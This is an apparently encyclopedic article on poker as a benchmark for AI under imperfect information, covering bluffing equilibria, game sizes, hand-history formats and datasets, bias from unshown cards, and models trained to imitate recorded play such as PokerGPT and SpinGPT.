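# Poker as a Test of Learning Systems under Imperfect Information

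## How poker hides information and why that makes it a test

Poker is a family of card games in which players bet on who holds the best hand while some of the cards stay hidden. It is the standard example of what game theorists call a game of imperfect information. Chess and Go are games of perfect information because both players see the whole board. A good poker player has to work out what an opponent may hold from the opponent's bets, and has to bet in a way that reveals little about its own cards.

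Mathematicians studied poker long before computer scientists did. Émile Borel and John von Neumann, who founded game theory, wanted a mathematical reason for bluffing, and many early papers in the field used small poker games invented for study (Bowling, Burch and colleagues, 2017, *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*). Sustained work on poker programs began at the University of Alberta in 1992, and from 2006 the Annual Computer Poker Competition set programs against one another. Most of this research uses Texas hold'em, and the firmest results concern its two-player form, called heads-up.

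### Hold'em and two smaller games

A hand of heads-up hold'em begins with two forced bets, the small blind and the big blind, which is normally twice the size. Each player receives two private cards, and a first round of betting follows. Three shared cards (the flop) are then dealt face up, followed by a fourth (the turn) and a fifth (the river), with a round of betting after each step. On its turn, a player can fold and give up the pot, call to match the opponent's bet, check if there is nothing to match, or bet or raise. When a player folds, the other takes the pot and nobody has to show a card. If both players are still in after the fourth round of betting, they turn over their cards in the showdown, and the player who can make the best five-card hand from its two private cards and the five shared ones wins. Limit hold'em fixes the size of every bet and caps the number of raises, while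 no-limit hold'em lets a player bet anything from a minimum up to its whole stack.

Researchers measure winnings in big blinds so that they can compare results across different stakes. They usually report thousandths of a big blind per hand (mbb/hand, or mbb/g in some papers) or big blinds per hundred hands (bb/100), and 1 bb/100 equals 10 mbb/hand. A heads-up player who folds every hand alternates between losing half a big blind and a whole one, for an average loss of 750 mbb/hand, or 75 bb/100. In 2015 a program named Claudico lost to a team of professionals by 91 mbb/hand. This is only about an eighth of the loss from folding every hand, but *DeepStack* (Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues, 2017) describes it as a huge margin.

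Hold'em is too big to work through on paper, so theorists use two miniature versions of poker. Kuhn (1950), in *Simplified Two-Person Poker*, cut the deck to three cards, now usually a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in one chip and receives one card, and the third card stays hidden. Player one checks or bets one chip. If player one bets, player two calls or folds. If player one checks, player two can check or bet, and player one calls or folds if player two bets. If neither player folds, they show their cards and the higher one wins.

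*Bayes' Bluff* (Southey, Bowling and colleagues, 2012) describes Leduc hold'em, which keeps more of the real game. Its deck has six cards, three ranks in each of two suits. Each player puts in one chip and receives one private card. After a round of betting, one shared card appears and a second round follows. Bets are two chips in the first round and four in the second, with at most two bets per round. A private card that pairs the shared card beats any hand that does not. Leduc remains in use because a computer can calculate perfect counter-strategies for it. *StratFormer* (Caen, Winands and Soemers, 2026) uses it for that reason to test a program that adapts to its opponents.

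### What a player knows

When player one in Kuhn poker holds the queen, the opponent has either the jack or the king, and player one cannot tell which. These two situations form an information set, which is the set of all game situations that a player cannot tell apart given what it has seen. Player one must therefore use the same strategy in both. In hold'em, the player's own cards, the shared cards and the betting so far determine the information set. Before the flop, it covers 1,225 situations, one for each pair of cards that the opponent could hold. After the flop 1,081 remain, and on the river 990.

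The public state consists of the face-up cards and the betting so far, which both players have seen. A range is a probability distribution over the private hands that a player may hold in a given public state. Strong players think in ranges and rarely assign an opponent one exact hand.

A strategy gives, for every information set, a probability for each legal action. If all those probabilities are zero or one the strategy is pure, and the player always does the same thing in the same spot. Otherwise it is mixed. (Strictly, a mixed strategy picks at random among complete plans for the game, whereas choosing afresh at each decision is a "behaviour strategy". Kuhn proved in 1953 that the distinction makes no difference to a player who remembers everything it has seen and done.)

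Betting changes ranges, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, gives the size of the change. Suppose an opponent reaches the river with a strong hand 30% of the time and a weak one 70% of the time. It always bets the strong hands and bets a quarter of the weak ones. Now it bets. Then

$$P(\text{strong}\mid\text{bet})=\frac{0.30\times 1}{0.30\times 1+0.70\times 0.25}=\frac{0.300}{0.475}\approx 0.63.$$

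The bet has roughly doubled the probability that the opponent has a strong hand, from 30% to 63%. A check would have reduced it to zero, because this opponent never checks a strong hand. In hold'em, the same calculation covers every possible pair of cards instead of two classes of hand. It multiplies each hand's probability by the chance that the opponent would have played it this way, then rescales the results so that they add up to one. When a new shared card appears, the probability of every hand containing that card drops to zero.

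The uncertain input is the share of weak hands the opponent bets, assumed here to be a quarter. If the opponent bet half of them, it would be strong only 46% of the time after the same bet. Interpreting a bet therefore requires some assumption about the opponent's strategy.

### Why good play has to be random

The fraction of weak hands a player should bet is easiest to work out in the last round, with 100 chips in the pot and a bet of 100. The bettor holds either a hand that is certain to win if called or one that is certain to lose. The caller's hand falls between the two, so it beats only a bluff.

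Suppose the bettor never bluffs. The caller learns to fold every time, which makes it profitable to bluff with every weak hand. Once the bettor does that, the caller learns to call every time, and bluffing loses chips. The bettor stops bluffing, and the cycle repeats. No pair of pure strategies is stable, provided the bettor has weak hands often enough.

The stable point is where neither side can gain by shifting. The caller risks 100 chips to win 200, the pot plus the bet. If a share $q$ of the bets are bluffs, calling earns on average

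$$200q-100(1-q),$$

which is zero when $q=1/3$. With fewer bluffs the caller should always fold, and with more it should always call. On the other side, a bluff risks 100 to win 100. If the caller calls with probability $c$, a bluff earns $100(1-c)-100c$, which is zero when $c=1/2$. So with a pot-sized bet, one bet in three should be a bluff and the caller should call half the time. For a bet of $B$ into a pot of $P$ the same algebra gives a bluffing share of $B/(P+2B)$ and a calling frequency of $P/(P+B)$. Bigger bets should contain more bluffs.

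In the Bayes example, 37% of the opponent's bets were bluffs, which is therefore slightly too many for a bet the size of the pot. The caller should call every time, for an average profit of about a tenth of the pot. To remove that profit, the opponent would have had to bet about 21% of its weak hands instead of 25%.

Bluffing at the right rate earns more than never bluffing or always bluffing. Suppose the pot is 100 chips, the bet is 100, and half of the bettor's hands are strong and half weak. A bettor who never bluffs, against a caller who has noticed and always folds, wins the pot half the time and averages 50 chips. A bettor who bluffs with every weak hand, against a caller who always calls, wins 200 or loses 100 and also averages 50. A bettor who bets all the strong hands and half of the weak ones averages 75, whatever the caller does. If the caller calls half the time, the bluffs themselves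 earn nothing on average, and the profit comes from the strong hands, which win an extra 100 chips whenever they are called.

The randomness can come from the deal instead of a coin, as long as the opponent cannot predict which kind of bet it is facing. In a classic model by von Neumann, each player's hand is a number between 0 and 1. With a pot-sized bet, the first player should bet its top two ninths and its bottom ninth and check everything between, which again gives two bets with strong hands for each bluff. The player bluffs with its worst hands because they have almost no chance of winning a showdown, so it gives up the least by betting them.

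A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, from which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy. Heads-up poker is a two-player zero-sum game, meaning that one player wins whatever the other loses. In such games, all equilibria have the same average result, called the value of the game, and a player who follows an equilibrium strategy averages at least that value against any opponent. One seat may have an advantage, but such a player cannot lose on average if they alternate seats, as Schmid (2021) points out in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*. Schmid also notes that chess, unlike poker, always has an optimal strategy that never randomises.

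Kuhn poker is small enough to check by hand. In one of its equilibria player one never opens the betting, and when player two bets it calls with the king, folds the jack and calls a third of the time with the queen. Player two, after a check, bets every king and a third of its jacks. The six possible deals are equally likely:

| Player one's card | Player two's card | What happens | Player one's average result |
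|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | Queen | both check | −1 |
| Jack | King | player two bets, player one folds | −1 |
| Queen | Jack | player two bluffs a third of the time, player one calls a third of those bluffs | +2/3 |
| Queen | King | player two bets, player one calls a third of the time | −4/3 |
| King | Jack | player two bluffs a third of the time, player one always calls | +4/3 |
| King | Queen | both check | +1 |

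The results add up to −1/3, so player one loses 1/18 of a chip per hand on average, which is the value of the game. Player one cannot do better against an opponent who plays correctly, because the disadvantage comes from acting first.

Mixing makes a player harder to grade. At equilibrium, a player who mixes between calling and folding earns the same on average from either, since otherwise it would always choose the better one. A single call or fold is therefore neither right nor wrong. The frequency of calling can be wrong, but detecting that requires many hands or an inspection of the strategy itself. Billings (2006), in *Algorithms and Assessment in Computer Poker*, makes this point by comparing poker with backgammon, where a position typically has one best move.

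### Fixed opponents and adapting ones

None of this is needed against an opponent who never changes. If the opponent's probabilities are fixed, they are part of the environment, like the shuffled deck. Poker then becomes a partially observable decision process, in which a single decision-maker sees only part of the situation and the odds of what happens next are fixed. Southey and colleagues work in this setting. Their procedure builds a tree of everything the player could observe, averages over the cards and the opponent's actions, and at each of the player's decisions takes the action with the highest expected value (the average number of chips it wins or loses, including all later betting). The result is a best response, the strategy that wins the most against that opponent, and it doesn't require randomising.

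A player can use Bayes' rule even when the opponent's strategy is unknown, provided that strategy doesn't change. The player starts with a probability distribution over possible strategies and updates it along with the probabilities of the opponent's cards. A showdown reveals which cards went with which bets. Folded hands slow the learning because the player has to sum over every hand the opponent could have held.

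Game theory becomes necessary once the opponent reacts. In Kuhn poker, if player two always folds the queen to a bet, player one should bluff with every jack, which cuts its average loss with that card from one chip to half a chip. But if player two notices and starts calling with the queen, each of those bluffs loses two chips. The odds that a bluff succeeds therefore depend on player one's own behaviour, which a decision process with fixed odds cannot represent. Southey and colleagues say their assumption of an unchanging opponent is unrealistic, but they make it because modelling opponents who learn is hard even in very small games.

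A match against a frozen program is a decision process, however sophisticated the program. The result can show that a player infers hidden cards well and plans accordingly, but not how the player would fare against an opponent looking for its weaknesses.

### Why a position cannot be solved alone

An analyst cannot evaluate a poker position by ignoring the earlier play and searching forward. This works in chess because the value of a position does not depend on how the players reached it.

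In the earlier river example, with 100 chips in the pot, the bettor averaged 75 chips when half of its hands were strong. If only a fifth are strong, and the shared cards, pot and betting are unchanged, it can bet 30% of its hands at the correct ratio and averages 30 chips. The difference comes from which hands the bettor would have folded or played differently on earlier rounds, which depends on its strategy and is not visible at the table. The problem is also circular, because how to play the flop depends on what the river will be worth, which depends on how the players would have played the flop. This is why Bowling and colleagues say that a position after the start of an imperfect-information game has no unique value.

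Assuming a range for the opponent and solving from there only partly fixes the problem. Suppose the caller assumes that exactly one bet in three is a bluff. Calling and folding then earn the same, so "always fold" is a correct solution to that position on its own. But it is terrible as part of a whole strategy, because the opponent is free to change their range and bluff with everything.

For this reason, the search methods that succeeded in chess did not carry over to poker, and for years programs computed a complete strategy before play began. DeepStack, by Moravčík and colleagues, instead searched during play. To do this safely, it had to keep track of its own range and a list of values, one for each hand the opponent might hold, that limited what the opponent could expect from the position.

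### How large the games are

Whether a strategy for the whole game can be computed in advance depends on how many decisions the game contains. Johanson (2013) counted them in *Measuring the Size of Large No-Limit Poker Games*. The count is simple for limit hold'em because the betting options in each round do not depend on earlier bets. On the river, the cards one player sees can have been dealt in 56,189,515,200 ways, and 5,670 betting sequences leave a player with a decision to make. Multiplying these gives about $3.19\times10^{14}$ information sets, and the three earlier rounds add only a quarter of one percent.

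Betting histories in no-limit poker cannot be counted separately for each round, because every bet changes how much the players have left to bet. Johanson's program grouped together histories that leave the same options open and counted the histories in each group. The count took nearly two days for the largest game in the competition.

| Game | Information sets |
|---|---|
| Kuhn poker | 12 |
| Leduc hold'em | 288 |
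| Heads-up limit hold'em | $3.19\times10^{14}$ |
| Heads-up no-limit, blinds 1 and 2, stacks of 400 chips | $1.39\times10^{48}$ |
| Heads-up no-limit, blinds 50 and 100, stacks of 20,000 chips | $6.38\times10^{161}$ |

Some papers, including one by Caen and colleagues, give 936 information sets for Leduc because they treat the two suits as different, which doesn't affect how to play. Counts of game states are also larger because they include both players' private cards. In hold'em, they are larger by a factor of about 990, the number of hands an opponent can hold on the river.

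The no-limit figure is comparable to that for Go, which Moravčík and colleagues put at about $10^{170}$ decision points. But a larger game is not necessarily a harder one. Both no-limit games in the table have stacks of 200 big blinds, and the larger one divides the same money into smaller chips, which alone multiplies the count by more than $10^{113}$. Johanson doubts that a player gains much from distinguishing a bet of 99 from one of 101 when the stack is 20,000. Still, no computer can store a number for each of $10^{161}$ situations. Limit hold'em is near the edge of what computers can handle. Johanson estimates that the standard form of counterfactual regret minimization, a widely used self-play algorithm, would need 523 terabytes of memory for it. Bowling and colleagues later computed a near-perfect solution on a cluster of 200 machines by compressing the data.

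### The case for poker, and its limits

*The Challenge of Poker* (Billings, Davidson and colleagues, 2002) makes the best-known argument for using poker as a test. Programs had beaten the best humans at chess, checkers and Othello largely by searching deeply through positions that both sides could see. The paper argues that poker, unlike those games, requires a program to act on incomplete knowledge, manage risk, model several competing opponents, deceive them, and cope with information that may be deceptive. It adds that real-world decisions involve similar difficulties.

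In their worked example, a player in a ten-player limit game holds the seven and six of diamonds and has paired the seven on the flop. A cautious opponent keeps betting and almost certainly has a pair of queens. The turn card gives the player a chance at a straight, and the player raises, even though it believes its hand is worse. The opponent might fold. If not, he will probably check the river, so the raise costs no more than calling twice would have, and it wins an extra bet if the straight comes in. The straight does not come and the queens win, but the raise was still sensible. Nearly every step in the reasoning was a belief about how this particular opponent plays.

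Poker is also a practical test because games in general have well-defined rules, a clear goal and measurable results, as Billings notes. Researchers can therefore spend their time on the scientific question instead of building a simulator and arguing about what counts as success.

Those conveniences also limit what poker can test. Palomäki, Laakasuo and colleagues (2020), in *Poker as a Domain of Expertise*, describe poker as complex but well defined, and much of its convenience comes from being well defined. A poker player knows before the first bet exactly which hands the opponent could hold and how likely each one is. Somebody negotiating a contract has no such list of possibilities, and drawing one up may be the hardest part of the job. Poker as researchers play it also involves no language. Players signal only by betting, so deception means betting weak hands at a suitable rate, and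 they never have to tell a plausible lie or notice one. The payoffs are chips, so there is no doubt about what each player wants. In the two-player game, the players' interests are also strictly opposed, so trust and cooperation have no value. An ordinary hold'em table seats eight to ten, and with more than two players the theory is weaker because an equilibrium strategy no longer protects the player who follows it.

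## What public hand histories record and leave out

To interpret an opponent's bet, a player needs some idea of how that opponent plays, and the obvious source is a record of earlier hands, known as a hand history. It lists the stacks, the forced bets, every action in order, the shared cards and any private cards that became known. Hundreds of millions of hand histories are free to download. Most come from programs playing one another, and most histories of human games lack the private cards that researchers would most like to see.

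### One hand in the PHH format

Chess and Go have standard notations for recording games. To give poker one, Kim (2023), in *Recording and Describing Poker Hands*, proposed the Poker Hand History (PHH) format, a plain text file that people and programs can both read and that covers eleven kinds of poker. One of the samples in PHH's *Motivational Examples* is the first televised million-dollar pot, which Tom Dwan won from Phil Ivey in 2009 with Patrik Antonius as the third player. These are its main entries:

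| Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `variant = "NT"` | The game is no-limit Texas hold'em |
| `antes = [500, 500, 500]` | Each player pays $500 into the pot at the start |
| `blinds_or_straddles = [1000, 2000, 0]` | Player 1 posts the small blind and player 2 the big blind |
| `min_bet = 2000` | The smallest bet allowed |
| `starting_stacks = [1125600, 2000000, 553500]` | The chips of Ivey, Antonius and Dwan, in that order |
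| `d dh p1 Ac2d` | The dealer gives player 1 the ace of clubs and the two of diamonds |
| `d dh p2 ????` | The dealer gives player 2 two cards that nobody recorded |
| `p3 cbr 7000` | Player 3 raises to 7,000 (the code covers completing, betting and raising) |
| `p2 f` | Player 2 folds |
| `p3 cc` | Player 3 checks or calls |
| `d db Jc3d5c` | The dealer turns over the flop |
| `p3 sm 7h6h` | Player 3 shows the seven and six of hearts (without cards, the same code means giving up the hand unseen) |

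Dwan raised to 7,000 before the flop, Ivey reraised to 23,000, Antonius folded and Dwan called. Ivey bet 35,000 on the flop, and Dwan called. The four of hearts on the turn gave both men a straight, and Dwan's was higher. Ivey bet 90,000, Dwan raised to 232,600, Ivey moved all in and Dwan called.

The required fields include neither the size of the pot nor the cost of that last call. A program works them out by replaying the hand. Dwan put in his whole stack of 553,500, Ivey matched it, and Antonius left behind his ante and his big blind, so the pot was

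$$2\times 553{,}500+500+2{,}000=1{,}109{,}500.$$

Antonius's stack of exactly two million is a placeholder. PHH's *Related Works*, which discusses the same hand, lists the real figure as unknown. The placeholder causes no problem here because Antonius folded immediately. However, the file doesn't mark the number as invented, even though the format has a way to mark a stack as unknown.

Optional fields hold the players' names, the event, the date, the currency and the time allowed per action. Final stacks are also optional, but they matter in real-money games because a program cannot deduce the house's cut of the pot (the rake) from the betting. Checking the arithmetic can reveal a wrong bet but not a wrong label. In another of the format's sample hands, the tournament is event 58 in the file and event 52 in the accompanying text.

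According to PHH's *Required Fields*, antes and blinds apply in reverse order when only two people play. In a heads-up file with blinds of `[1, 2]`, player 1 posts the 2. A program that misses this rule assigns each blind to the wrong player.

### Older logs

Poker sites had kept text logs long before PHH. The log format of PokerStars, one of the largest sites, records Dwan's first raise as "Hero" raising $5,000 to $7,000. Hero is the player from whose perspective the log is written. The log gives Hero's private cards at the start of the hand, and other players' cards only if they show them. Commercial analysis software can read the logs because they are consistent enough, but Kim complains that the format is wordy, poorly documented and limited to games that PokerStars offers. *Hand History*, the manual of the free poker library PokerKit, lists converters for the logs of six sites and of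 the Annual Computer Poker Competition.

The format of the hands played by Pluribus is at the other extreme, with one line per hand. Brown and Sandholm built Pluribus for six-player no-limit hold'em and tested it against professionals in 2019. In a sample that PHH reproduces, the betting reads `fr225fffc/cr475c/cr1225c/cc`, where f is a fold, c is a check or call, r is a bet or raise, and a slash separates rounds. The line then lists all six players' private cards, the shared cards, each player's result and the names. It does not identify who makes each bet, so the reader has to work that out from the order of play.

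In this hand, Bill bet the flop and the turn with an ace and a seven, hoping to make a flush, but missed it and lost 1,225 chips to Budd's pair of jacks. Pluribus had folded a pair of twos before the flop, which included a third two. Folded cards stay hidden at an ordinary table, so nobody else would have known this.

Kim compared the three formats on the 10,000 Pluribus hands. The average hand took 125 bytes in the Pluribus format, 545 in PHH and 885 in the PokerStars format. The Pluribus format is so short because it assumes six players, equal stacks of 100 big blinds and one variant of poker.

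### The main collections

Most public hand histories are now in one archive. Kim's paper came with 10,088 hands. Version 3 of *A Dataset of Poker Hand Histories*, posted on the research repository Zenodo in September 2025, has about 642 million, almost all from the computer competition. The University of Alberta's *Michael Maurer's IRC Poker Database* describes the largest older collection outside that archive, which comes from a chat server that was running before the first real-money poker sites opened.

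| Collection | Period | Hands | Players | Private cards on record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IRC database | 1995–2001 | over 10 million | people, for play money | those shown |
| Competition, no-limit heads-up | 2009–2017 | 278.8 million, about 160.6 million of them unique | programs | all |
| Competition, fixed-limit | 2009–2014 | 341.2 million | programs | all |
| HandHQ | 1–23 July 2009 | 21.6 million | people, for money | those shown |
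| Pluribus | 2019 | 10,000 | professionals and one program | all |
| Televised final table | 2023 | 83 | professionals | those the broadcast revealed |

The archive of no-limit competition hands contains many hands more than once. For 2014 it has 48.0 million hands, of which 24.0 million are unique, because each appears a second time with an estimate of its expected result. For 2016 it has 65.5 million records of only 17.0 million hands, since the organisers also split the same logs into different bundles. For 2017 it has 91.5 million records of 45.75 million hands. Adding the unique hands from those three years to the 73.8 million from 2009 to 2013 gives 160,575,000. A researcher who trains on the archive without removing the copies gives the later years two to four times their proper weight. There are no logs from 2015 because the organisers did not hold the full competition that year,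 as Waugh (2014) had announced in the discussion group *computer poker*.

The IRC hands come from Internet Relay Chat, an early online chat system. Michael Maurer wrote a program called Observer that monitored the poker channels and logged every game it detected. Many of the players were serious students of the game, although people usually play carelessly for play money. Players could join the higher tables only after winning consistently at the lower ones. One regular, Chris Ferguson, became world champion in 2000.

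The HandHQ hands come from six real-money sites, including 8.3 million from PartyPoker and 3.1 million from PokerStars. The stakes run from "25NL" to "1000NL", which by the usual convention means big blinds from 25 cents to 10 dollars. The hand count includes only uncorrupted logs.

The 83 televised hands are from the last day of the $50,000 Poker Players Championship at the 2023 World Series of Poker. That event rotates through nine kinds of poker, so there are about nine hands of each. They are useful for testing whether software handles unusual rules but far too few for studying anyone's play. According to PHH's *Validation*, the televised hands were checked against the stack sizes on screen, and the Pluribus hands against the published results.

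A search for poker data will also turn up *Poker Hand* (Cattral and Oppacher, 2006), which does not record play. It contains 1,025,010 sets of five cards, each labelled from 0 (nothing) to 9 (royal flush), with no players, bets or hidden cards. A fixed rule determines the label, and the difficulty for a learning program is to discover that rule from the suits and ranks. A program with a perfect score can recognise a full house, but the score is no evidence that it can play one. *PokerBench* (2025), a test for language models, does contain betting decisions, but its correct answers come from solvers, which are programs that compute near-equilibrium strategies, and not from recorded play.

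### The cards nobody shows

Players who fold keep their cards hidden, and so do most players who win because everyone else folded. The hands visible in an observer's log are therefore mainly those that reached a showdown, and they are not typical.

Losing some of the hands would not by itself bias the record. Suppose a player bets the river 90 times, 30 of them as bluffs, and the opponent calls half the time. Because the opponent can't see the player's cards, the log shows on average 15 bluffs and 30 strong hands, so bluffs still make up one third of the total.

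Hands shown at showdown are a biased sample when the chance of reaching a showdown depends on the cards. Suppose a player bets the flop 100 times, with 40 strong hands and 60 weak ones, and the opponent folds to half of all bets. On the turn, the player bets all of its remaining strong hands but only a third of the weak ones. It checks the other weak hands and folds them when the opponent bets. Neither player bets the river.

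| What happens | Strong hands | Weak hands |
|---|---|---|
| Player bets the flop | 40 | 60 |
| Opponent folds on the flop | 20 | 30 |
| Player gives up on the turn | 0 | 20 |
| Opponent folds on the turn | 10 | 5 |
| Showdown | 10 | 5 |

The log shows 15 hands, and a third of them are weak. The player was weak on 60% of flop bets, but 35 of those 60 bluffs won without a showdown and the player abandoned another 20, so their cards don't appear in the log. Anyone who took the visible hands as typical would greatly overestimate the strength of this player's flop bets and fold too often.

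Mixing opponents causes a similar error, even within a single round. Suppose a player bets the river 100 times against cautious opponents, who call a fifth of the time, and half of those bets are bluffs. The player also bets 100 times against stubborn opponents, who call four fifths of the time, and a tenth of those bets are bluffs. Overall, 30% of the player's bets are bluffs. But the log contains 10 bluffs in 20 called bets against the cautious opponents and 8 in 80 against the stubborn ones, so only 18% of the called bets are bluffs. Good players bluff more against people who fold more, so this pattern is likely in real data.

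A researcher can correct the second error by giving each visible hand a weight equal to one over its chance of being visible. Each called bet against a cautious opponent counts as five bets, and each one against a stubborn opponent as 1.25. The 18 visible bluffs then become

$$10\times 5+8\times 1.25=60,$$

which is the right number. This works because the log records who the opponent was and how often that opponent called.

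In the two-round example, the weights depend on the hidden cards. A strong hand had a one in four chance of reaching a showdown and a weak hand one in twelve. To calculate these chances, a researcher would already need to know how often the player gives up with weak hands, which is part of what the researcher was trying to learn from the data.

Folded cards are harder still, because an observer's log almost never contains them, so there is no sample to reweight. Before the flop, an analyst can infer which hands a player folded by subtracting the hands it played from all possible hands, since the deck deals every pair of cards equally often. On later rounds, the same subtraction requires an estimate of the range the player brought to that point. That estimate comes from a model of the player's strategy, so any error in the model carries over into the conclusions.

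The missing cards exist, since the site's server dealt them. Kim suggests that sites keep complete records for audits and catching cheats, and give players copies with the other players' cards removed. Withholding those cards protects players, whose strategies would be easy to copy or attack if every folded hand became public, but it leaves outside researchers with the biased sample.

### Logs with every card

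The Annual Computer Poker Competition's logs include both players' cards even when a hand ends in a fold. *acpc server* describes the competition's software, in which one dealer program runs the match, sends messages to the players and writes the log. The messages hide the opponent's cards, but the log lists both players' cards side by side, in the same layout as the Pluribus format.

A researcher can therefore count how often a program bluffed, including every bluff that worked, and see which hands it folded. In the two-round example, the log would show all 60 weak hands. The researcher can also test a method for inferring hidden cards by hiding one player's cards from it and comparing its guesses with the actual cards.

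Even a complete log does not record a player's strategy. If a program calls with a certain hand 30% of the time, the log shows only whether it called or folded on each occasion. Estimating the 30% takes many repetitions of the same situation. Situations repeat often before the flop, because there are only 1,326 possible starting hands and the first few bets tend to follow familiar patterns, but by the river they almost never repeat. The competition's largest no-limit game has about $10^{161}$ information sets, and 160 million hands can cover only a tiny fraction of them. Researchers therefore have to group similar situations together, and their estimates depend partly on how they group them.

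The players in these logs were programs entered in the competition from 2009 to 2017, some of them weak by today's standards. They started each hand with fresh stacks, many chose among a handful of bet sizes, and none got tired or angry. A model of typical play built from the logs describes these programs and may predict human play badly.

The Pluribus hands come closest to filling the gap between the two kinds of record, because they show every card the human professionals held, including the hands they folded. But there are only 10,000 hands, and the professionals knew they were playing a program, which may have changed how they played.

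### Who the human players were

The HandHQ logs are anonymised, so a researcher cannot tell whether an account belonged to a professional, a beginner or a program, or check the account's results elsewhere. All the hands come from 23 days in 2009, before solvers were in common use, so the collection is a better guide to how people played then than to how they play now.

Public hand histories also contain too few hands per player to show much about individuals. Suppose one player appears in 5,000 hands and bets the river in 100 of them, and opponents call 50 of those bets. If 17 of the 50 are bluffs, the estimated share is 34%, with a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. A caller breaks even against a pot-sized bet when one third of such bets are bluffs, so a caller cannot tell from these data whether to fold or call, even before allowing for the bias from unseen cards. Pooling thousands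 of players shrinks the margin, but the result then describes an average player rather than any particular opponent.

Professionals wanted much larger samples. Rodriguez (2009), in *Online Poker*, reports that Brian Townsend had played 20,000 hands himself and gathered another 30,000 from third parties to prepare for a match against "Isildur1". Full Tilt Poker suspended Townsend as a sponsored professional for 30 days. The dispute was about the records of other people's hands, since sites normally let players keep records of hands they played in. In January 2010, the Microgaming network stopped players from downloading hand histories in bulk, according to KDnuggets' *Microgaming Network Ends Data Mining of Poker Hand History* (2010).

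HandHQ's collection dates from a few months before these events. The archive's listing describes the logs as "scraped" and does not mention player consent. Removing names reduces the harm to players, but it does not address the complaint people made in 2009 that strangers were studying hands they had never played in.

### Datasets from 2025 and 2026

Players can avoid both problems by publishing their own records. *SpinGPT* (Maugin, 2025), a language model for three-player tournaments, used 320,000 decisions from 8,800 games that Maugin played professionally between 2018 and 2020. A player's own log includes their cards even in hands they folded, so there is no selection among Maugin's decisions. The log still has the usual gaps in opponents' cards, and a model trained on such data learns one person's habits. Kamel, Rastogi and colleagues (2025) instead generated more than two million hands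 for *Emergent World Beliefs* because they could find no large, fully documented collection.

The newest records come from games involving language models. One public dataset, *arena pokerkit hands*, has six-player hands from May 2026 in which models such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 play against older poker programs. It includes private cards even when there was no showdown, which an observer's log would omit. In one hand that ended on the flop, a program put in 355 chips, nearly 18 big blinds, with a queen and a four that had not made a pair, and then folded.

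The dataset's table has no column for the betting. It lists the cards, the last round reached and each player's profit or loss, so a reader can see that the program lost 355 chips but not whether it bet them or called with them. Several of the programs are also labeled as trained for Leduc hold'em, the six-card miniature game, so their play is a poor model of competent hold'em.

In *Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026), ten language models played 900,000 hands of heads-up no-limit hold'em, and the system recorded their written reasoning along with their actions. Each pair of models played every deal twice with the seats swapped, so there are at most 450,000 separate deals. Replaying deals this way is standard in computer poker tournaments, so hand counts in the older competition logs may also overstate the number of separate deals.

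Game Arena also revealed both players' cards to the models after every hand, whether or not there was a showdown, to help them adapt to each other within a 100-hand session. This removes the bias toward showdown hands from the logs, but it also changes the game. A model could count how often its opponent had bluffed, whereas an ordinary player has to estimate that from the few hands that reach a showdown. Adapting successfully in these matches is therefore weaker evidence of skill at inferring hidden cards than doing so at a normal table.

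## What models learn from recorded hands

To train a model on hand histories, researchers hide part of each record, usually the next action, and have the model predict it. The model receives the stacks, the betting so far and the cards that one player could see, and gives each possible action a probability. Training raises the probability of the action the player took. Maugin's SpinGPT learned from a professional's decisions in this way. It reads a line of text with the positions, stacks, cards and bets, and writes "r6.5" to raise to 6.5 big blinds. In a fill-in-the-gap task, the hidden part can be any item in the record, including a card, and the model may also see what happened later in the hand.

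Neither task scores a model by the chips it would win or lose. A model gets full credit for predicting a terrible call if the player made that call, so it can learn good poker only to the extent that the recorded players played it.

### Copying players and their mistakes

With enough data, a model's best prediction is how often the player takes each action. Suppose half of a player's pot-sized river bets are bluffs, when a third would be correct. If a model copies the player accurately, half of its pot-sized river bets will also be bluffs. With 100 chips in the pot before the bet, an opponent who always calls these bets gains an average of 50 chips per call over folding.

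A model trained on many players at once learns their average, unless the record distinguishes between them. Averaging sometimes helps. For example, if one player never bluffs and another bluffs with every weak hand, the average is to bluff with half of the weak hands, which is exactly right when half of all hands are strong. But averaging cannot remove mistakes that most players share. The PHH documentation's *Discussion* suggests using large databases to model the average player, so that a program can learn to exploit common weaknesses. This use makes sense because a model of an opponent should include the opponent's mistakes.

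A model that copies perfect players can still be weak. In the Kuhn poker equilibrium described earlier, player one calls a bet with the queen a third of the time. A model that always picks the most likely action never calls with the queen. Player two can then bluff with every jack, which triples player one's average loss from 1/18 of a chip per hand to 1/6. The model would still agree with the original player on two thirds of the decisions to call or fold with the queen, the highest rate possible for any fixed choice.

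Copying the exact frequencies fixes this problem but leaves another. Player one never opens the betting in that equilibrium, so even a log of a million hands would never show player two facing a bet. A copy of player two could match the log perfectly and still fold to every bet. An opponent who noticed would bet every time and win a chip per hand.

Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026), in *Matching Multiple Experts*, prove that this problem is general. They study Markov games, where, unlike in poker, the players can see the current state. A copy that exactly matches how often the experts take each action in each state is itself an equilibrium if the experts' play visits every state. If their play misses some states, an equally exact copy can lose to a clever opponent by an amount on the scale of the largest loss the game allows. More data of the same kind doesn't necessarily help. *Learning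 Equilibria from Data* (2025) derives a limit on a copy's distance from equilibrium that shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, but the limit is multiplied by a coefficient, possibly infinite, for how poorly the data covers the situations that a deviating opponent would create.

### PokerGPT and SpinGPT

Two projects show how much the choice of recorded hands matters. Each fine-tuned an existing language model (trained it further on narrower data) and tested it against Slumbot, a heads-up program that won the 2018 computer poker competition.

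For *PokerGPT*, Huang, Cao and colleagues (2024) started with over a million PokerStars games and kept about 120,000, selecting games that reached a showdown and favouring players with high win rates. They also trained a second model to score actions, with players' win rates as labels, and used its scores to train the language model further. The finished 1.3-billion-parameter system beat Slumbot by 158 ± 49 mbb/hand over 10,000 hands.

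To test the effect of player quality, they trained separate versions on 50,000 games each:

| Win rate of the players copied (mbb/hand) | Copy's result against Slumbot (mbb/hand) |
|---|---|
| above 1,500 | +1,221 |
| 600 to 1,200 | +1,034 |
| 0 to 500 | +608 |
| below 0 | −574 |

The results are in the order one would expect if copies inherit their players' mistakes, but their sizes are hard to believe. The top two rows would mean that Slumbot lost faster than a player who folds every hand, and they are hard to reconcile with the finished system's much smaller win.

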